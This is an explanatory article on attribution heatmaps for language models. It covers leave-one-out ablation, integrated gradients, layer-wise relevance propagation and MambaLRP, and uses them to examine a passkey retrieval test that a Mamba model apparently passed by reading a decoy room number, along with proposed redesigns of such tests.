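# Using attribution heatmaps to debug language models and design better capability tests

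## What an attribution heatmap shows and how it is computed

An attribution heatmap colours each word in a language model's prompt by how much it contributed to some part of the model's reply. The idea comes from image recognition, where heatmaps mark the pixels that led a model to choose a label such as "elephant". Researchers use heatmaps to find out why a language model made a particular mistake and to check whether a test measures the intended ability.

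Tests need such checking because most of them score a model by counting how often its answers match the correct ones, which doesn't show what the model based its answers on. If a test presents a long contract and asks on what date it ends, a model can output the right date because it used the termination clause, or because nearly every contract of that type ends on 31 December. Both answers earn the same mark, but anyone who wants to predict how the model will do on an unusual contract needs to know how it arrived at the date.

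*Why did ChatGPT say that?*, a Leap Laboratories post that introduces a heatmap tool, argues that when a model is asked to explain an answer, its explanation depends on the new question as well as the original one, and may differ from the true cause of the answer. The values in a heatmap come instead from the model's computation or from experiments on it.

### One output token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The program that runs the model picks a token, usually a probable one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based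 XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, write the logit of a candidate token w as a product of two lists of numbers:

logit(w) = x · U(w)

Here x is the list the model has computed by the end of its final layer for the last position in the text, and U(w) is a fixed list for w. The heatmap has to trace this number back to the words of the prompt.

A heatmap therefore explains a single output token, so an answer of twelve tokens has twelve heatmaps. Each token before that point receives a relevance score, positive if it favoured the output and negative if it counted against it. Tokens the model has already written count as input for later ones, which can confuse an investigator. *ContextCite* (2024), a paper on tracing model statements to passages in the prompt, gives the example of a model that writes "He was born in 1990" and then "He is 34 years old". An investigator can trace the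 birth year to a passage, but the age may seem to have no source, because the model could derive it from its own previous sentence.

The investigator also chooses which number to explain. It can be a token's logit, its probability, its log probability or, in contrastive attribution, the difference between the logits of two competing tokens.

### Taking words out

The most direct way to find out whether a model depended on a token is to remove the token and run the model again. This is ablation. In its simplest form, leave-one-out, the relevance score of token i is

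R(i) = f(x) − f(x without i)

where x is the whole prompt and f is the number under investigation. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, treat this score as the reference for judging faster methods, because it depends only on what the model outputs and not on how its programmers arranged the arithmetic inside.

Suppose a model continues the prompt "Ana: Oslo. Ben: Rome. Ana lives in" with "Oslo" and gives that word a probability of 0.80. All the numbers in this example are invented. The investigator deletes one word at a time, leaves the punctuation in place, and records the new probability of "Oslo".

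| Word removed | Probability of "Oslo" without it | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (in the list) | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Oslo | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Ben | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Rome | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Ana (in the last sentence) | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| lives | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| in | 0.74 | 0.06 |

In a heatmap with red for positive scores and blue for negative ones, "Oslo" would be dark red and both occurrences of "Ana" medium red. "Rome" would be pale blue, because it competes for the same position and removing it makes the answer more probable. The rest would be nearly white. A model that matches the name in the last sentence to the name in the list should produce roughly this pattern. If both occurrences of "Ana" had scored zero and "Oslo" had still scored 0.78, we would suspect that the model outputs whichever city comes first.

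The scores in the table add up to 1.45, more than the answer's original probability of 0.80, because leave-one-out counts the same loss several times. Deleting "Oslo" removes nearly all of that probability, and deleting either "Ana" removes a good part of it. The scores also depend on the scale. *AttriBoT* (2024), which scores whole passages, uses the drop in log-probability. On that scale "Oslo" scores 3.69 and the "Ana" of the last sentence 0.58, a ratio of more than six to one, compared with about two to one in the table. A heatmap of the same measurements on the log scale would show one dark word and not much else.

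Ablation doesn't require access to a model's internals, only an interface that returns probabilities or, if necessary, just text. Leap Laboratories' tool, PIZZA, supports both. It can measure the change in the reply's probability or the change in its meaning, which it estimates using embeddings (lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings). PIZZA can't access a closed model's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, so it uses the one from GPT-2, an older open model. Leap Laboratories acknowledges that this may obscure details.

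Their post applies the method to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. In the prompt, Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils" and John enters the room. The model is asked what John thinks is in the box, with the instruction "Answer in 1 word". It got the answer wrong. In the heatmap, the tokens "in 1 word" scored between 0.26 and 0.31, while the tokens of the label, on which the right answer depends, scored 0.09 each. The model did better after the instruction was changed. The scores show that the label counted for little, though they don't quite support the post's claim that the instruction outranked the contents of the box, since "apple" scored 0.36. The second run, with the altered prompt, is what makes the diagnosis credible, because the heatmap only suggested what to alter.

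Ablating a prompt of n units takes n + 1 runs, and for long prompts *AttriBoT* reports that this requires orders of magnitude more computation than generating the reply. PIZZA can reduce the number of runs by deleting large overlapping chunks first and subdividing only those that matter. Ablation also produces text nobody would write, and a model may react to the oddness of "Ana: Oslo. : Rome." as much as to the missing name. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, mentions a variant that replaces each token with a plausible alternative instead of leaving a gap.

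### Gradients, and why a flat slope misleads

The other families of methods need the model's weights and intermediate values, so they work on models that anyone can download, or inside the company that owns a closed one. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) lists this requirement as a limitation of its technique, which the next section covers.

A gradient is a slope: it measures how fast an output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. A language model begins by replacing each token with its embedding, and a single backward run through the network gives the slope of the output logit with respect to every number in every embedding. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the number it belongs to and adds up the products for each token:

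R(t) = Σₖ xₜₖ · ∂logit/∂xₜₖ

where xₜₖ is the k-th number in the embedding of token t. In a network that did nothing but add up weighted inputs, this would agree exactly with leave-one-out, at a fraction of the cost. Language models are not like that.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how gradient times input can fail, using the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives x no credit, even though only x could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

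Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to measure the slope all along the way and not just at the end point. The investigator chooses a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it can be used to check the software. In practice, a program approximates the integral by adding up slopes at separate points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within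 5% in most cases, though a translation model took 100 to 1,000.

The weak point is the baseline. For images, a black picture reasonably represents the absence of content. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings, which don't correspond to any word. Bau Lab lists alternatives such as padding tokens, average embeddings or random text, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. Arras and colleagues object that there is no criterion for choosing among the settings in ordinary use, where no one knows what the correct heatmap looks like.

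### Attention weights

Most current language models are Transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. At each layer, the model computes for each position in the text how much weight to give to that position and to each one before it. The weights add up to one, and the model mixes information from the tokens in those proportions:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) and O = AV

Q and K hold a list of numbers for each position, which the model uses to compute how well two positions match, and d is the length of each list. A holds the weights, V holds the information from each position, and O holds the resulting mixture. The model computes the weights whenever it runs, and they closely resemble relevance scores, so they can seem suitable for colouring the prompt.

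This mostly does not work. A token can receive a large weight and still contribute almost nothing if its values in V are close to zero. From the second layer on, each position also contains a mixture of several tokens. Attention rollout is meant to track this mixing by multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers, but, as You and colleagues point out, it still leaves out V and the large feed-forward blocks between attention layers, where much of the computation takes place. Attention weights also cannot be negative, and they are the same whichever output token the investigator asks about, so in the example above they could not separate evidence for "Oslo" from evidence for "Rome".

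### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output logit and divides it up backwards, layer by layer, until every bit of it belongs to some input token. For an ordinary layer, in which neuron j adds up contributions zᵢⱼ from the neurons below it, the rule is

R(i) = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × R(j)

with a very small number added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. In words, each neuron hands its relevance down in proportion to what it received on the way up. If three inputs contributed 8, 4 and −2 to a neuron with the value 10, and that neuron holds a relevance of 5, the inputs get 4, 2 and −1.

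The shares again add up to 5. This follows the conservation rule, under which the relevance scores in each layer, down to the input tokens, sum to the output logit. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, value the rule because it ties the scores to the scale of the output. A token with a relevance of 2 accounts for a fifth of a logit of 10. Arras and colleagues add that networks contain biases, constants that a layer adds regardless of the input, which absorb some of the relevance and leave it unassigned to any token. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) tested the rule on two small Transformers by comparing the output score with the sum of the input scores. The two did not match with gradient times input, but with the paper's proposed LRP variant the sum followed the output score closely, with mild deviations.

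Attention is hard to handle because the network multiplies two computed quantities, A and V, and a product has no natural division into shares. A variant called CP-LRP treats the attention weights, A, as constants and passes all the relevance to V. AttnLRP assigns half to each factor and carries A's half further back through the softmax. You et al. show how arbitrary equal splitting can be with a network that computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the 4 gets 12 and the other two numbers get 6 each. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Both results obey the conservation rule, but the most relevant number changes with the order of multiplication even though the computed function is the same. Leave-one-out, which replaces one number at a time with zero, gives each of the three a score of 24.

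So conservation fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided among the inputs, and not all variants conserve the total. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that in image models AttnLRP retained only 0.29 of the relevance and CP-LRP 0.82, although AttnLRP's maps were better at locating the relevant part of the image. Anyone treating relevance scores as percentages of an output should check how much of the output was lost during backward propagation.

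### When two passages each suffice

Leave-one-out can miss passages that a model relies on when they contain the same information, which matters a great deal for anyone who tests models on documents. Suppose that passages A and B both contain the year in which a bridge opened, 1932. A model gives "1932" a probability of 0.90 with both passages, 0.90 with either one alone and 0.05 with neither (again, the numbers are invented). Removing only A or only B changes nothing, so each scores zero, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.85. An investigator who saw only the two zeros would conclude that the model had answered from memory, when its answer depended almost entirely on having at least one of the passages.

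This is common in documents that repeat themselves. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined questions about long visual documents, using six-page inputs that always included a copy of the decisive fact. In 41–56% of the items, masking the region that human annotators had marked as the source did not change the answer, but removing every instance of the fact did. Information the model learned in training can also act as a second copy. *ContextCite* acknowledges that, in this case, its method may assign a low score to a passage that plainly supports the statement.

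Passages can also be deleted in combination, but 20 passages have 190 pairs and over a million possible subsets, too many to test them all. *ContextCite* deletes random subsets and fits a linear model to the results, with one coefficient per passage. This helps in the bridge example. If each passage has a 50% chance of being kept, B is missing in half of the runs. A's presence makes a difference of 0.85 in those runs and none in the others, so A and B each get a coefficient of about 0.43. The benefit shrinks with each additional copy. With five copies, any one of them matters only when the other four are missing, which happens in one run out of sixteen, so its coefficient falls to about 0.05.

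*Cited but Unused* (2026) measured the effect of this problem by testing how well deletion methods identify the sources of claims in a model's answers. It scored them by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. ContextCite, with 64 random deletions per claim, scored 0.507 on the one model tested, which is no better than guessing. The paper's explanation is that when evidence is redundant, the model can still produce the same value from another passage or from memory, so the drop is small whatever the true source was.

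Plain gradients can fail in the same way. When either passage suffices, the output is nearly flat, as it is in part of Sundararajan and colleagues' one-input network, so small changes to A or B hardly affect it. Integrated gradients avoid this problem if the baseline blanks out both passages and nothing else, because the two passages' scores must then add up to 0.85 and cannot both be near zero.

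### Testing a heatmap by masking

A heatmap is a claim about what the model's output depended on, and the degree to which the claim is true is the heatmap's faithfulness. The standard check is to act on the claim. The tester masks the most relevant token, then the next most relevant as well, and so on through the prompt, recording the output score after each step. If the ranking is right, the score should collapse early. The tester then starts again from the full prompt and masks in the reverse order, least relevant first, in which case the score should hold up until near the end. The area between the two curves gives a single number:

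faithfulness = area under the curve (least relevant first) − area under the curve (most relevant first)

In the Oslo example, masking the top-ranked word lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.02. Masking the lowest-ranked word, "Rome", raises it from 0.80 to 0.90, so the two curves separate after the first masked word.

In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues applied this check to Meta's 2023 model LLaMA 2 7B as it predicted the next word in Wikipedia text. Random rankings scored −0.07, close to zero as expected, and gradient times input was hardly better at 0.18. Integrated gradients scored 4.05, CP-LRP 7.85 and AttnLRP 10.93. Attention rollout scored −3.49, which means that masking the tokens it ranked lowest did more damage to the predictions than masking the ones it ranked highest.

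Because the masks accumulate, the check can expose the redundancy problem. If a leave-one-out heatmap gives both bridge passages a score of zero, they rank among the least relevant tokens, so the reverse order masks them early, and the output collapses once both are masked. But masking, like ablation, creates unnatural text, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that a score may fall simply because the network was not trained on anything like the masked input. The ranking of methods also depends on which check is used. On BERT, an older and smaller language model, You and colleagues found that CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did, even though it did worse on masking tests. Good performance on one check is therefore some evidence for an LRP heatmap, but well short of proof that it is right about a particular prompt.

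### The needle test and the shortcut

Much of the work on heatmaps and test design concerns the needle-in-a-haystack test, or needle test, a simple test of how well a model handles long text. The tester inserts a sentence such as "The passkey is 4817" (the needle) into a long stretch of irrelevant text (the haystack) and asks for the passkey at the end. The tester repeats this with the needle at different depths and with haystacks of different lengths to produce a grid of results. The usual score is retrieval accuracy, the share of trials in which the model outputs the right number.

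The test is easy to run and mark, which explains much of its appeal. It is also open to shortcuts, which are cues that yield the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to solve sums by tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to small, unintended movements by its questioners.

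In a needle test, the digits themselves might be the unintended cue, like the questioner's movements. If the passkey is the only number in the haystack, a model can score 100% by outputting whatever number it finds, without connecting the question to the sentence that answers it. A faithful heatmap for the first digit of the answer would mark "4817" as highly relevant whether or not the model made that connection, so high relevance on the needle doesn't show that it did. The word "passkey" should be relevant in both the needle and the question if the model matched the two, and barely relevant in either if the model only looked for digits.

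## The passkey test that a model passed by reading the wrong number

In 2024, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran the needle test and used heatmaps to check where the model's answers came from. In one case that recalled Clever Hans, the model passed by writing the hidden passkey, 6300. But the heatmap for the token "300" showed relevance on an earlier sentence, "Pass the key to room 6300", instead of on the sentence that stated the passkey. The strength of this evidence depends on the heatmap method, which the researchers had to develop first because their model was not a Transformer.

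### What a Mamba model is

Mamba is a design for language models that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, describe it as a recurrent network, one that processes text in order and carries a memory forward, which can still be trained as efficiently as a Transformer. The memory is a list of numbers called the state. At each token, a layer updates the state and computes an output from it:

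hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input at position t, hₜ is the state after that token, and yₜ is the output. A controls how much of the old state remains, B controls how much of the new input enters the state, and C controls what the layer outputs. Older state-space models kept A, B and C fixed after training, but a Mamba model computes them from each input, so the design is called selective. It can process "The grass is green" with little change to the state and store a number that follows the word "passkey".

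Doubling the length of a text doubles the work for a Mamba model but roughly quadruples it for attention, which compares every position with all the earlier ones. However, a Mamba model can't go back to the text when the question arrives. It has to answer from whatever its state still holds, whereas a Transformer can compare the word "passkey" in the question with every earlier token. The needle test is therefore a natural one for Mamba, and it matters which part of the text the stored number came from.

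### Three repairs to gradient times input

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues started from gradient times input and checked, layer by layer, whether it obeyed the conservation rule. It broke the rule in three components, so they changed the calculation in each and called the result MambaLRP.

The simplest of the three is an activation function called SiLU, which multiplies a number by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the number itself:

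y = x · σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. The slope is 1.091, because raising x also raises the factor σ(x). Gradient times input multiplies the slope by 2 and gets a relevance of 2.182, which is 0.420 more than the output. The repair holds σ(x) constant at 0.881 during the backward pass, so the slope is 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1.762. With negative inputs, the error can reverse the sign. At x = −2, the output is −0.238, but gradient times input gives +0.182, so evidence against an answer would appear as evidence for it. The repaired rule gives −0.238, which matches the output.

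The state update has a similar problem, because A, B and C all depend on the input. In a made-up example where the state is a single number, the old state is 4, the new input is 2, B is fixed at 1 and the model sets A to a quarter of the input, which is 0.5. The new state is 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 4. Gradient times input gives the old state a relevance of 0.5 × 4 = 2. The new input affects the result both directly and through A, so its slope is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2 and its relevance is 2 × 2 = 4. The two relevances add up to 6, but the new state is only 4. MambaLRP treats A, B and C as constants, so the old state and the new input each get a relevance of 2, which adds up to 4.

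This resembles what CP-LRP does with attention weights, and the drawback is that an input gets credit for the content it adds to the state but not for its influence on what the state keeps. In a needle test, the words "The pass key is" may matter mostly because they cause later layers to store the digits that follow. To the extent that this influence runs through A and B, MambaLRP leaves it out, and the heatmap will show those words too pale.

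The last component is a gate, which multiplies the output of each Mamba block's state-space part by a second quantity computed from the same input. If the two factors are 3 and 4, the product is 12, and gradient times input assigns 12 to each factor, or 24 in total. MambaLRP treats half of the product as constant, so each factor gets 6. AttnLRP's equal split uses the same idea.

The programmer can do this with existing software by marking the chosen quantities as constants and running gradient times input as usual, in one forward and one backward pass. On a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, an explanation took 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.97 seconds for integrated gradients with 30 points along the path. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the output score with the sum of the relevance scores, the two were far apart under gradient times input and close under MambaLRP. They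 attributed the remaining gap to biases.

### How faithful the repaired heatmaps are

The researchers tested faithfulness by masking and measured it with the same difference between two areas that Achtibat and colleagues used. They trained Mamba models of three sizes to classify texts from four collections: film reviews as positive or negative, short medical biographies by occupation (five classes), pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, and tweets by emotion (six classes). The table gives the results for the largest model, with 2.8 billion parameters, the size they also used in the needle test.

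| Method | Film reviews | Biographies | Sentence pairs | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.007 | −0.037 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | −0.043 | −1.434 | 0.083 | −1.533 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 0.331 | 4.314 |
| Attention rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 | 0.292 | 0.530 |
| MambaAttr | 0.341 | 5.326 | 0.343 | 3.849 |
| LRP without the Mamba repairs | 0.820 | 5.305 | 0.731 | 5.094 |
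| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 0.899 | 5.637 |

Mamba has no attention weights, so attention rollout and MambaAttr both depend on rewriting its state updates as if it did. MambaAttr also uses gradients. MambaLRP came first in every column, and also for the two smaller language models and an image model. Its lead varied a good deal. On tweets with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it scored 5.397, compared with 5.199 for LRP without the repairs.

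The researchers also tested the method with one repair removed at a time. On film reviews, the full method scored 1.978 with the smallest model. The score fell to 0.577 without the state-space repair, 1.721 without the gate repair and 1.943 without the SiLU repair. Removing the state-space repair lowered the score by far the most. Removing the SiLU repair lowered it by less than 2% on this task, although the researchers call all three repairs essential.

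A further comparison suggests that a heatmap's quality doesn't come from conservation. Instead of splitting the relevance at the gate, one can hold the second factor constant and pass all the relevance to the state-space output, which also obeys the conservation rule. But this ranked the words in film reviews worse than the method did with no gate repair, scoring 1.577 against 1.721. The order was the same on the image model.

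The main limitation of these results for the needle test is that they come from a different kind of task. The models were classifying short texts, and the heatmaps explained the score of a class such as "positive". In the needle test, the heatmap explains a generated token and divides its score among as many as 2,048 others. The masking results are a reason to prefer MambaLRP to its rivals there, but they don't measure how often it finds the right sentence in a long prompt.

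### Biographies and long documents

The researchers used the method in the needle test and in one other analysis. Both times, they counted where relevance fell across many texts instead of interpreting a single heatmap.

For the medical biographies, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took the five most relevant tokens for each prediction and counted gendered words such as "she". In the smallest model, these made up 5.8% of the top tokens for nurses, all of them female words, and 0.9% for surgeons. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the shares were 4.2% and 0.1%. An earlier study had found 24% and 14% for GPT-2. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues take the drop between the two Mamba models as a sign that larger models are less biased, but two models are weak evidence for that. The count also doesn't measure how many predictions would change if "she" became "he".

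They also had the smallest Mamba model write ten tokens of summary for each of 127 documents of up to 8,192 tokens, and recorded how far back the ten most relevant tokens lay each time. Most were among the last few tokens, but some came from all over the document. When summarizing a 5,775-token text, the model gave 1972 as an album's release year, and the heatmap marked earlier dates that supported it.

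A comparison with two of Meta's Transformers, Llama 2 and Llama 3, shows how such a count can mislead. Llama 2 had been trained on texts of at most 4,096 tokens, and its output became incoherent on longer ones. One summary of an 8,000-token document consisted mostly of a single repeated Cyrillic letter. Judged only by the distances, though, Llama 2 would have seemed the best of the three models at using long documents, because it appeared to draw on its input more evenly than Mamba or Llama 3 did. The distant tokens with high relevance were mostly line breaks and the marker that opens a text.

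### The needle test and a new score

For the needle test, the researchers used a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They took prompts from lvwerra's *needle-llama3-16x512*, a public dataset on Hugging Face. The haystack repeats a few short sentences ("The sky is blue. The sun is yellow. Here we go.") until the text is long enough. The researchers placed the passkey at eleven depths in texts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, for 33 combinations, and had the model complete the phrase "The passkey is". They stopped at 2,048 tokens because the model was fine-tuned at that length and they weren't testing how it handled longer texts.

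Where other testers would have reported retrieval accuracy, they introduced explanation-based retrieval accuracy, or XRA. For each trial, MambaLRP ranks the tokens by relevance, and the tester checks whether the top K include the needle. The most natural way to write this is

XRA = trials in which at least one of the top K tokens lies in the needle / all trials

They set K to 2. In most of their examples, the most relevant token was the one just before the generated token, as one would expect of a system that continues text. The evidence for the passkey usually ranked second, so with K = 1 the score would have been close to zero even for a model that relied on the needle every time.

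"At least one" is a guess, though. The paper says only that one compares the positions of the top tokens with the needle's position, and anyone who wanted to reproduce the score would have to settle several other matters:

- A passkey such as 6300 is two tokens, "6" and "300", each with its own heatmap. The paper doesn't say which of them counts, or what happens if they disagree.
- The needle could be the digits alone or the whole passage. In the printed example the passage runs to three sentences and states the passkey twice.
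- It is unclear whether a trial with a wrong answer can still score if the relevance is in the right place.
- There is no figure for the number of prompts behind each of the 33 combinations.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that, on the plain test, the model retrieved the passkey and the relevant tokens lay where the passkey was. Chance can't explain the location of those tokens, because the passage with the passkey is about 17 tokens long. A token picked at random would land in it about 3% of the time in the shortest texts and less than 1% of the time in the longest.

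The result is still weaker than it sounds. The passkey was the only number in the haystack, so a model that merely looked for digits would also get a perfect XRA. The score can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut makes the model rely on text other than the passkey.

### The room number

In the prompt with the room, the model gave the right passkey but read its last three digits from the room number. The text opened with "Pass the key to room 6300". The actual passkey came after a stretch of filler: "The pass key is 6300. Remember it. 6300 is the pass key". More filler and the question followed. After writing "6", the model correctly wrote "300", and MambaLRP placed the relevance for that token on the "300" in the room number.

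Retrieval accuracy only checks whether the model's answer matches the passkey, so it counts this trial as a success regardless of which of the three copies the model used. XRA records the position of the evidence, so it would count the trial as a failure, assuming the other top token was the "6" the model had just written.

"Pass the key" is a good decoy because it contains the words of "pass key" in the same order and a number follows soon after. A model that associated the question with any number near those words could easily pick the room number. If the room number had been 4512, such a model might have given 4512 as the passkey, and the error would have shown up in the ordinary score. The researchers conclude that the model focused on the wrong number and that such heatmaps can help people design better tests.

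Rezaei Jafari and colleagues probably added the sentence about the room themselves. A related dataset on Hugging Face uses the same filler and the same three-sentence needle, but its text begins with the needle or the filler and doesn't mention a room. The researchers also point out that a tester can design such data to include misleading information. If they did so here, the case shows that a model can pass for the wrong reason, but they didn't find it in ordinary testing.

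### Did the model really use the room number?

The evidence is one heatmap of one token in one prompt. The paper doesn't report how many prompts with a decoy the researchers tried or how often the relevance fell on the decoy, so the rate could be one in two or one in five hundred.

The paper doesn't report an ablation of this prompt either. The obvious ablation, deleting the sentence about the room, would run into the redundancy problem and wouldn't settle much, because the real passkey would still appear twice. Deleting the needle and keeping the sentence about the room would be more informative. If the model still answered 6300, we would know that the sentence about the room was enough to produce the answer, but not that the model had relied on it when the real passkey was present.

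A heatmap method that works backwards through the network can assign more relevance to one copy of the number than to the other, even when deleting either copy changes nothing. This makes it attractive for a prompt like this one, but it also means that deleting a copy, the simplest independent check, can't verify the heatmap where it would be most useful. The better check is to give the room and the passkey different numbers, which changes the test itself.

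The choice of token is also a problem. The model had already written "6" before it wrote "300", so it could complete the number by finding an earlier "6" and copying what came next, which is "300" in all three copies of the number. The model chose which number to give when it wrote "6", so the heatmap for that token would be better evidence of whether it had confused a room with a passkey. The paper doesn't discuss that heatmap. The model may have found the passkey in the right place, written "6", and only then completed the number from the nearest match in its state.

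Finally, each trial under XRA with K = 2 either passes or fails. If the "300" in the room number had a relevance of 0.31 and the "300" in the needle had 0.30, the trial would fail, although the model would have depended on both about equally. The discussion of the example gives no scores for the two passages, so we can't tell whether the room number was much more relevant or only slightly more.

These doubts don't affect the criticism of retrieval accuracy, which doesn't depend on a heatmap. When a decoy and a needle contain the same digits, a score based only on the answer can't show which one the model read. It is still uncertain whether this model took the number from the decoy on this prompt.

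### Scores with a similar purpose

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) had already compared relevance with the known location of the evidence, using questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects. If the correct object covers N pixels, one of the paper's scores, relevance rank accuracy, is the share of the N most relevant pixels that lie on the object. On questions that the model answered correctly, LRP averaged 0.72 and integrated gradients 0.53.

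To evaluate heatmaps, the 2020 paper assumed that a model with the right answer had used the right object, and counted any relevance outside that object as the heatmap's error. XRA evaluates models, so it assumes that the heatmap is right and counts such relevance as the model's error. A low score fits either explanation, and the 0.72 shows that even a relatively good method can put more than a quarter of its top pixels outside the object. Some of the model failures that XRA records may therefore be heatmap errors.

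Later researchers don't seem to have adopted XRA, at least under that name, though *LRP4RAG* (2024) uses relevance scores to detect when a model that answers from retrieved documents has made something up. Needle tests still mostly score the text of the answer. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) hid a slightly ungrammatical sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park and awarded points for each keyword in the reply, up to five for the full sentence. One model reproduced the sentence with its grammar corrected and got only three points. The researchers noticed this when they read the outputs, and added a rule that gave such answers four. This error was the reverse of the one with the room number, because a string comparison had marked down a model that had plainly found the needle.

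*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) still requires an exact match, but it uses a random five-character code in the text of old books. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) inserts a random six-digit number into ordinary text and keeps only the trials with correct answers, to ensure that the model relied on the inserted statement. This works if the number appears only once in the prompt, because the model can't know a random number from training. Six random digits are very unlikely to occur twice by accident, but the check fails if something else in the prompt repeats the number, as the room number did. A correct answer also doesn't establish that the model matched the question to the statement rather than picking out a number that looked out of place.

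*Memory as a cache* (2026) has a way to measure that last possibility without a heatmap. Its needle is a key of eight tokens followed by a value of one token, and the prompt ends with a key that the model should complete. The test compares two versions, one with the matching key at the end and one with a different key:

conditional gain = log p(value | matching key) − log p(value | different key)

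If a model gives the value a probability of 0.60 after the right key and 0.05 after a wrong one, the gain is 2.48 in natural logarithms. If it outputs the odd token whatever the key, both probabilities are 0.60 and the gain is zero, although an exact-match score would count its answer after the right key as correct. The paper also measured how much the needle's presence alone raised the value's log-probability. The average increase was 0.25 at the training length, but it reached 1.0 in individual combinations of settings, which would make the value about 2.7 times as probable with no contribution from the key.

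Conditional gain needs only the model's output probabilities, and it detects a model that finds numbers indiscriminately, which XRA would pass. But it doesn't show where the answer came from. A decoy that resembles the key, as "Pass the key" resembles "pass key", would contribute more after the matching key than after a different one, so the subtraction wouldn't remove its effect.

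## Retrieval tests redesigned to rule out shortcuts

The heatmap for the 6300 prompt suggested that a model could pass a needle test by copying a room number. A tester can check this by rewriting the prompt so that the room number and the passkey lead to different answers. The model's reply then shows which of the two it used, so the test also works on closed models.

### Four versions of the passkey prompt

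The four versions below are an invented example. They all have the same filler and the same final words, "The passkey is", and differ only in the sentence about the room and the passage with the passkey. A needle reader is a model that takes its answer from the passage with the passkey, and a decoy reader is one that takes it from the sentence about the room.

| Version | Room number | Passkey | Needle reader's answer | Decoy reader's answer | Does the answer tell them apart? |
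|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 6300 | 6300 | 6300 | 6300 | No |
| Conflicting number | 6412 | 6300 | 6300 | 6412 | Yes |
| No decoy | none | 6300 | 6300 | 6300, the only number left | No |
| Decoy only | 6412 | none | No passkey in the text | 6412 | Yes, if the model is free to decline |

The version without a decoy is a useful baseline, although it doesn't separate the two readers. If a model fails it, the model can't handle the needle at this length, and we can learn little about decoys from its errors on the other versions.

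The conflicting room number is 6412 because the heatmap was computed for the token "300", which the model wrote after "6". If the tokeniser splits 6412 into "6" and "412", it starts with the same token as the passkey, 6300, and the two answers diverge at the token where the heatmap showed the problem. Running a second prompt with a room number such as 4512 separates a copying slip from real confusion between the room number and the passkey, which the heatmap for "300" could not do. A model that finds the right passkey and writes "6" may then complete the number from whichever earlier "6" it matches first. It might answer 6412 to the first prompt, but it would answer 6300 to the second, where no other number starts with "6". A model that mistakes the room number for the passkey would give the room number both times.

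The decoy-only version is harder to interpret. Because the prompt "The passkey is" leads into a number, even a model that relies on the needle may give the only number available. The tester should instead ask an ordinary question and allow "none" as an answer.

Position and repetition can also provide shortcuts. In the original prompt, the passkey appeared twice, after the room number. A model that output the last number, or the most frequent one, would appear to read the needle in every version that contains one. The tester can avoid this by stating each number once, placing the decoy after the needle in half of the prompts, and drawing new numbers for each trial.

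If the model's probabilities are available, the tester can also measure how close it came to the wrong answer. After the model has written "6", the margin is

margin = log p("300") − log p("412")

With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01, the margin is 4.55. With 0.55 and 0.40, it is only 0.32, although the model gives the right answer in both cases. The margin therefore shows a near tie that XRA's pass-or-fail result would hide.

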